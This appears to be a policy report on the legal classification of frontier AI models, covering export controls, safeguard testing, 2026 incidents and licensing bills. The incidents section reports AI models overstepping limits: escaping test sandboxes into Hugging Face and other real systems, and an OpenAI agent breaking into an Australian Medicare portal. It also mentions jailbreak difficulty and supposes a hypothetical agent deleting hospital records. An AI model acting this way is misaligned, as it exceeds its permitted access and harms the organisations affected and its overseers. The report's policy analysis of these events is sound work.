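The evidence required should depend on how hard the decision is to reverse. METR argues similarly about releases that a few months of extra risk may be tolerable with a closed model, because its developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows they are too weak. A developer can't do that with published weights. Officials could therefore justify a brief delay to an open release on preliminary evidence, but a permanent listing should require repeated tests and a comparison with rival models. Agencies tend to renew brief controls, as the State Department has done since 2015 with its "temporary" rule on intelligence software,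 so a short control would need a firm end date.

### Safeguards or the underlying model?

Much of the disagreement in June came from confusing tests of Mythos, which show what the weights can do, with tests of Fable, which show what a member of the public can get from them. The latest versions still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

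Safeguards matter very little in deciding whether to let a company export or publish a model's weights, because whoever holds the weights can remove them. Hong and colleagues' trial is relevant to that decision because its participants used models without safety filters. For decisions about API access, evidence about safeguards is essential. A dangerous model with reliable filters may be acceptable as a service but not as a download, a difference that a single label for the model hides.

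Testing safeguards is difficult too. The *BioTIER* benchmark (2026) tests whether models refuse risky biology requests. A high score shows that a model refuses plain requests, but not that it can withstand a determined attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' study of mid-2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1 before its release in September 2026, but such results depend on how hard the testers tried.

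A developer can also change its safeguards at any time. In August, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters because they were stopping harmless work, and the number of blocked biology requests fell by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept its limits on riskier fields such as virology. The change may well have been right, but officials relying on tests from July would have had outdated evidence. A classification based on safeguards should therefore require the developer to give notice of major changes. Anthropic had no general legal duty to do so under US export law.

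### What would move a model back down?

Wide foreign availability is the strongest reason to relax an export control. If customers can download an equally capable foreign model, a licence requirement mostly reduces American companies' sales. Officials would have to compare specific abilities, since a foreign model may match an American one at programming but lag behind in biology. Foreign availability makes the control less useful without making the model any less dangerous, so availability is a weaker reason to drop testing or safeguards at home.

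Working safeguards could justify returning a hosted model to the commercial category while its weights stay under control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did something close to this when he lifted the June restrictions after Anthropic retrained its filter. Officials' views on what needs blocking can also change quickly. By September, Anthropic was letting any Fable 5.1 customer search code for flaws, the ability that had led to the June dispute.

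Benign test results are harder to use, because a trial that finds no effect may have been too small. The novice trial made several forecasters somewhat less worried, but it couldn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. Stronger evidence would combine several trials that were large enough to detect a worrying effect and included skilled users and current models. Even then, the results would apply only to the models tested, which their developers would probably have replaced by the time the results were published.

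## What have incidents changed, and what would a worse one bring?

An incident can change official opinion much faster than a trial can. In 2026 AI models broke into several organisations' computer systems, including an Australian government portal. In December two companies announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Governments responded with inquiries, warnings and draft laws, but as far as the public record shows, none changed a model's legal category because of these events.

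### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. After hearing this, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

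In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The company's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed it. Staff came across the missing batch of transcripts while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

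Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with Claude Mythos 5, although it had deliberately connected the model to the internet. The institute asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

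The European Commission questioned both companies under the AI Act, and the Japanese government included a duty to prevent such break-ins in its draft bill. US officials do not appear to have used any binding power. The developers mostly made their own repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

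### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened on 19 June, a week after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and while his restrictions still applied. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

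Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read program files and created a small test file on the server, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

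The government first considered criminal law. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie said one relevant offence was unauthorised access to "restricted data", which in Australian law means data behind an access control, not nuclear secrets. An agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it did. Hattie thought that would be very difficult if the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen.

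OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). On 10 November the Australian government instead accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. These include considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The offence would largely avoid Hattie's problem, because a court would examine the company's precautions without needing to find intent behind the agent's actions.

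The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or for reporting incidents slowly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. All of these are rules for a commercial product. Reclassifying the model would have done little for Australia, because OpenAI was running the agent itself and Australian export controls cover what leaves Australia.

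### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers and do not immediately threaten the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods.

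The government had already acted on the information. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. New equipment for those networks must comply from 1 January anyway, under a schedule mentioned in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Everyone else received only advice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of their promises in the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September. Neither company appears to have received an export letter.

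The discoveries may already be on a control list even though the models are not. The Commerce Control List covers equipment designed to defeat encryption, along with the unpublished technology needed to develop it. A working method for breaking a common cipher could well qualify, and a company might then need a licence to explain it to a foreign engineer. But the companies kept the methods secret largely by choice. The list does not cover published technology, so the export rules would probably not have stopped them from posting a mathematical paper.

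### Why no model changed category

*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having gone from commercial software to something people view as a strategic national asset. That is a fair description of attitudes, but the law has not changed to match, and the incidents help explain why.

Export categories control who may have a technology. In the break-ins, the developer or an official tester was using a copy it was entitled to use. Putting the models on the US Munitions List would not have obliged anyone to disconnect a test environment from the internet, because the arms rules set no safety standard. Those rules could have made matters worse by requiring permission before a company shared technical details with a foreign victim.

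Cryptography is a better fit for a weapons category, since breaking other countries' ciphers is a classic intelligence advantage. But officials probably had more to lose than to gain from changing the models' category. The companies were already cooperating, and had seen in June what could happen if they refused. Rivals would have learned from a public listing which ability to look for. Repair also depends on banks, browser makers and governments around the world changing their systems, which is easier when companies can talk to them freely. Officials have not explained why they left the category alone, so these reasons are inferred.

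The US government restricted models only once in 2026, and no one had reported a victim when it did. Lutnick acted because researchers had shown how to bypass a safeguard on a publicly available model. The models in the later break-ins were inside companies or test laboratories and had no foreign customers to cut off. Public availability therefore seems to have mattered more than harm done.

### Four events that have not happened

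The table applies current law to four worse events. The categories are forecasts. The powers in the first-day column exist now unless marked otherwise, but applying them to these cases is an inference, because no government has had to do so. Events 1, 2 and 4 assume an American developer that also sells in Europe and Japan.

| Event | Place | Likely category afterwards | Tool on the first day | Needs a new rule or law | Out of reach |
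|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen weights reach a foreign military | US | Listed dual-use item, possibly a munition | Criminal charges; Entity List entry for the recipient | List entry for weights; federal security standard | The stolen copy |
| | EU | Commercial, perhaps with national export listings | Questions to the developer about its security | Common export-list entry | The stolen copy |
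| | Japan | Dual-use | Notice requiring a licence for further transfers from Japan | Control-list entry | Security at foreign laboratories |
| 2. A mass-casualty attack is traced to a model's help | US | Commercial at home, controlled for foreigners | Export letter; request to withdraw the model | Licensing or compulsory tests | Sales to Americans, if the company refuses |
| | EU | Commercial, systemic risk | Request to withdraw the model | Urgent interim orders | Sales outside the EU |
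| | Japan | Commercial | Inquiry and advice | Binding orders, as in the draft bill | A provider that ignores advice |
| 3. An open foreign model shows WMD-level ability | US | Outside export law once published | Entity List entry for the developer | Ban on American hosting | Downloaded copies |
| | EU | Commercial, systemic risk | Request to withdraw the model | Duties on people who hold copies | A developer with no business in Europe |
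| | Japan | Commercial | Public warning | Duties on developers with no service in Japan | Downloaded copies |
| 4. A model acts against its operator and causes serious damage | US | Commercial | Order to federal agencies to disconnect it | Power to halt a model at home; federal incident reports | The developer's internal copy |
| | EU | Commercial, systemic risk | Incident report; request to restrict the model | Clear rules for models still in research | Models never sold in Europe |
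| | Japan | Commercial | Inquiry and advice | Binding orders, as in the draft bill | Foreign laboratories |

**Stolen weights.** A theft is the event most likely to make the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restore the US list entry for weights that it removed in November. BIS could do so quickly through an interim rule. Without the entry, sending weights to a Chinese army unit may not breach the dual-use rules, because the catch-all control on ordinary military users in China has applied only to certain listed items. The theft would still be a crime.

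After a listing, someone who knowingly hosted or passed on a copy exported without a licence would probably break US law too. But someone abroad would still have the copy, and the listing would mainly protect the next model. A security standard for storing weights would address the cause better. The EU already has one for the most capable models, but no US federal statute sets one for commercial weights.

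After a mass-casualty attack, the developer would probably switch the model off before anyone ordered it to, as Anthropic did in June when the order covered only foreigners. If the developer refused, an export letter would have a firmer basis than Lutnick's had, since officials could point to an actual weapon. But the letter would be irrelevant if the attacker was an American in the United States.

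Investigators could read the attacker's chat history within days. Finding out whether he would have succeeded without the model would take much longer, and a trial on volunteers cannot show what one particular person could have done. Congress might legislate before the answer was known, as it did with satellites in 1998, and a law written just after an attack could easily cover every model above some size. Japanese officials would at least have a clearer basis for investigating than usual, because the AI law's inquiry power is written for harm that has already happened.

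Classification is least useful for an open foreign model, because the weights are already past the point at which Khawam says developers lose control. The US government could put the developer on the Entity List, which would deny it chips and slow its next model, but copies of the current one would remain in use.

The developer's own government is best placed to prevent this, before release. China's proposed licence for publishing powerful weights would give Beijing that chance if the developer were Chinese. After release, other governments would have to rely on the older controls on dangerous materials and equipment, which apply wherever the knowledge came from. They could also make DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

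**A model that acts against its operator.** Suppose an agent that manages a hospital group's computers locks out the staff and deletes records while trying to finish a task. The hospital group was entitled to use the agent and used it for an ordinary purpose, so neither weapons categories nor end-use controls would apply. A prosecutor would face the same difficulty over intent as in Australia.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous product, as it did with the network software SolarWinds Orion in December 2020. Private hospitals would not have to comply. The Federal Trade Commission might ask a judge to stop sales if the developer had known about the fault, but there would be no sales to stop if the damage happened inside the developer's own laboratory. The European Commission would face the argument, which lawyers have already raised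 over this summer's break-ins, that the AI Act does not cover research. Existing law is least prepared for damage inside a developer's laboratory, and the 2026 incidents suggest that this is also the event that has come closest to happening.

### Side effects of a stricter category

The June restrictions interrupted testing of Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute, which published its findings on 4 August, five weeks after Lutnick lifted the restrictions. If the State Department listed the model as a munition, the institute would need a US licence to resume testing, and so would its counterparts in Japan and Australia. Friendly governments would probably get licences eventually, but models change every few months, so the one they applied to test may be obsolete by then.

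Classifying a model as a munition would affect foreign staff first. A developer could lose the engineers who repair its safeguards, as nearly happened in June, and outside reviewers would have the same problem. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing transcripts for METR. If the model had been a munition, the company's lawyers would have had to check whether any transcript contained controlled technical data and whether any reviewer was a foreign national, and lawyers in that position tend to advise sharing less.

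The cryptography episode allows a rare comparison of open and secret research. Anthropic had published papers on attacks against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, but it is keeping other weaknesses secret. Independent cryptographers quickly concluded that the theoretical attack its models had found was not practical. Outsiders cannot assess the secret findings in the same way. Caputo and colleagues report that mixed messages made it hard even for cybersecurity experts to tell how serious the threat was, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. According to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, British officials confirmed that the discovery was real, but most users of the affected systems cannot verify this themselves.

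Withholding the methods was probably right, since a working attack would harm people who have not yet replaced their systems. The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two points can be compatible if the secrecy ends once the repairs are done, but a weapons classification has no such natural end. The Australian government has not released the full report of its Medicare review either, and the prime minister suggested national security was the reason, so outsiders cannot check whether the 18 recommendations match what went wrong.

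Reclassification could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts voluntarily. A company that expected each disclosure to push its models closer to a weapons list would have reason to search less thoroughly. The Australian review addressed this by recommending that the government explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses. It suggested modeling them on the country's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that cyberattack victims volunteer. The United States has no comparable protection written for AI developers, and under Lutnick's terms of 30 June, a report of a serious new flaw could be grounds for reimposing the controls.

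## Should frontier AI have a legal category of its own?

Australia and Japan plan to put new duties on AI developers while leaving their models in the commercial category. People in the United States disagree about whether that is enough. Some want officials to treat frontier models like weapons. Others would rely on ordinary product law or on export law with published limits. Anthropic's chief executive is among those who want Congress to write a licensing statute.

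### Handling models like weapons

A weapons-style regime would let officials act fast, keep dangerous methods secret and decide who gets the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes the argument about control, saying "You can't give models the control over humans" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The headline suggests he sees export controls partly as a way to discipline companies.

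The best argument for secrecy comes from physics. Mark and Scher recall that in 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists in America voluntarily held back several papers. One showed that graphite was an excellent moderator, the material that keeps a reactor's chain reaction going. German scientists mismeasured graphite, rejected it, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing the American paper might have shown them their mistake.

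Mark and Scher think the Atomic Energy Act gives Congress a precedent for classifying AI research, but they do not specifically endorse doing so. Under a similar statute, agencies could classify a dangerous training method even if a private company had invented it.

Their paper also describes the main difficulty. A bomb-maker who learns the physics still needs uranium or plutonium, which few people can get, whereas an AI researcher can send a better training method to a colleague, who can start using it the same day. Chips are arguably the scarce ingredient in AI, and the US government already licenses exports of the best ones, but chip controls do little to contain a method whose whole value is that it needs fewer chips.

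Szilard's secrecy also covered individual findings that the scientists chose themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI did much the same with their cryptography discoveries in December. That is a good precedent for keeping a particular method secret for a while, but a poor one for classifying a whole model that millions of people use.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in November, uses the weapons comparison differently. Its principle is "the more dangerous it is, the tighter the controls". Federal agencies and the national laboratories would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at big banks and nuclear plants, with full access to the models. Defence contractors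 that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

The proposal requires neither secrecy nor an export licence, so it would avoid most of the harm that a munitions listing would do to foreign staff and customers. It is a plan for a domestic safety regulator. It does not specify whether an examiner who found weak safeguards could stop a release, which is the power that current law does not provide.

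### Keeping models commercial

In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that "innovation, not precautionary regulation" made America the leader in AI. He praises President Trump for rejecting formal licensing in June's executive order, but worries that officials will have a growing role in choosing which "trusted partners" get a model early.

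Cremean warns that overzealous controls can cut American companies' foreign revenue and damage relations with allies. She thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective and any new ones should be narrow.

Requiring a licence for weights would also hurt open research. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models, and how a ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology. Downloaded models have an advantage for allied governments because Washington cannot switch them off by sending a letter.

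The usual objection to the commercial category is that it leaves the most important decision to the developer. In April, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview widely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that "No government could have stopped the company if it had chosen otherwise." The Commerce Department did stop a later version in June, but on a contested legal basis. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments over the past two years.

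Defenders of the commercial category can reply that companies still have to pay for the harm they cause. This liability gives developers good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and the victims would be dead or uncompensated.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as a compromise, because they think rules on models and rules on uses both face serious objections. This would avoid having to define a dangerous model in law, a definition that goes out of date quickly. The law would also cover what a company does with models it never sells. But it would not cover a small company with one unusually dangerous model, or anyone who copied that model.

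### Export law with published limits

Mayer Brown proposed a published entry under 0Y521, the control list's temporary category, as an alternative to private letters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use this category for an item that gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. An entry lasts one year unless BIS renews it. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada.

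Rivals with equally capable models would face the same limit. Officials would have to decide every year whether the entry was still worth keeping. This would be much fairer than a private letter to one company, and BIS could do it without Congress.

Skeptics will still object that export controls may not work on digital goods. Sherman thinks the historical record of such controls is poor. One reason, according to CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, is that officers can inspect a shipment of chips at the border but not a file or an online service. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the June restrictions were hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. That may have weakened the government's position, but Cody also notes that the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

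CSIS does not conclude that control is impossible, even for open-source systems. For hosted models, the harder problem is legal, because an export-control entry for model weights would not clearly cover API access unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. Neither the entry nor the act would let officials stop a sale to Americans.

### A licensing statute

Only Congress can close that last gap. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on AI policy, which Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei wanted officials to be able to "block or deter deployment" of any frontier model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, and he wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein thinks that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process.

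OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, came out the same month. It warns of cyberattacks, biological misuse and early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

The legal scholar Heath is suspicious of this agreement. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), written four days before the letter, he criticises government by "broad executive discretion" that avoids normal rule-making and, where possible, the courts. He objects to the secret designation of models under Trump's order and to the lack of criteria for choosing trusted partners. He thinks leading companies like this arrangement because they have access to the White House that smaller competitors lack. He argues that making the process compulsory would lock in their advantage.

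He is right about that particular process. But a statute could require public criteria and written reasons and let a rejected company appeal, which would help a small developer more than a large one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's benchmark for dangerous models is a sound basis for a compulsory system, although the order itself rejects one.

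ARI's conditions for a statute are that the government set binding standards, test models before release and check that developers comply. The government could hand some of the checking to private assessors later, but there is no independent market for such work yet. In the most serious cases, it could prohibit or pause deployment through a "fair and clearly defined procedure." ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would also require developers to report confidentially each quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and to report any material change within four business days.

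The hardest part is making rules quickly enough. Mark and Scher list the steps for a major federal rule: the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposal, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, sometimes more, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. If the agency wants to send developers a new questionnaire, paperwork rules can add 208 days, or about 268 if the budget office's final review is included. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November.

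Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. But the exemptions would remove some of the protections that Anthropic lacked in June, and letting an agency change its criteria overnight would be little better than regulating by letter. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agency change technical thresholds quickly while giving companies a prompt court hearing on any refusal. Vagle similarly advises building speech protections into a licensing system.

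Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that an agency could check whether a developer was obeying the rules, because limits on development as well as deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. A licence that applied only to releases would have missed this summer's break-ins, since several of the models involved were still in testing.

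### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a licensing law for frontier models, and the closest thing to one was a Senate draft. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, and the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

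It is unclear whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was still setting out principles in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants federal testing. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a Great American AI Act. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions the draft in its discussion of OpenAI's blueprint. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

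Whether federal law should override state law may be the hardest point to agree on. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national rule is one of the main reasons companies would want a federal statute, so a bill without one would probably lose some of their support.

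### What divides the sides

People who want weapons-style controls on frontier models usually think the models are more dangerous than people who want to keep treating them as commercial products do. Larger trials with current models and skilled participants would do the most to settle this disagreement, especially if both sides said in advance what result would change their minds.

They also disagree about whether a control is worth having when rivals are only months behind. Suppose an American model finds a type of software flaw that no open-weight model will find for another four months. If software makers need two months to fix the flaws, a control that works for only four months still gives them enough time. If they need a year, it mostly postpones the attacks. Researchers could measure both the lead over rivals and the time needed for fixes. The value of a control would probably differ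 between hacking and biology, because a new vaccine usually takes longer than a software patch.

Trust in the executive is a separate question. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect the public. The June case gives some grounds for that worry. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. War on the Rocks adds that it was unclear whether any third party had validated the claims against the models. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not their only target. Publishing test results would do the most to settle this, because anyone could see whether officials treated similar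 models alike. A court ruling on an export letter would also help by showing how much discretion the law gives officials.

Experiments can't decide whether the law should aim for safety or national advantage. If the aim is to keep American technology from rivals, it makes sense to restrict foreigners while Americans keep using the model. If the aim is safety, a user's nationality matters much less, and the law has to cover domestic sales too. The Export Control Reform Act serves both aims, so officials can switch between them without explaining why. Congress could settle the question by writing a purpose into a licensing statute and letting judges test each refusal against it. If that purpose were safety, it would be hard to defend denying a model to a hospital in Osaka while allowing a hospital in Ohio to use it.
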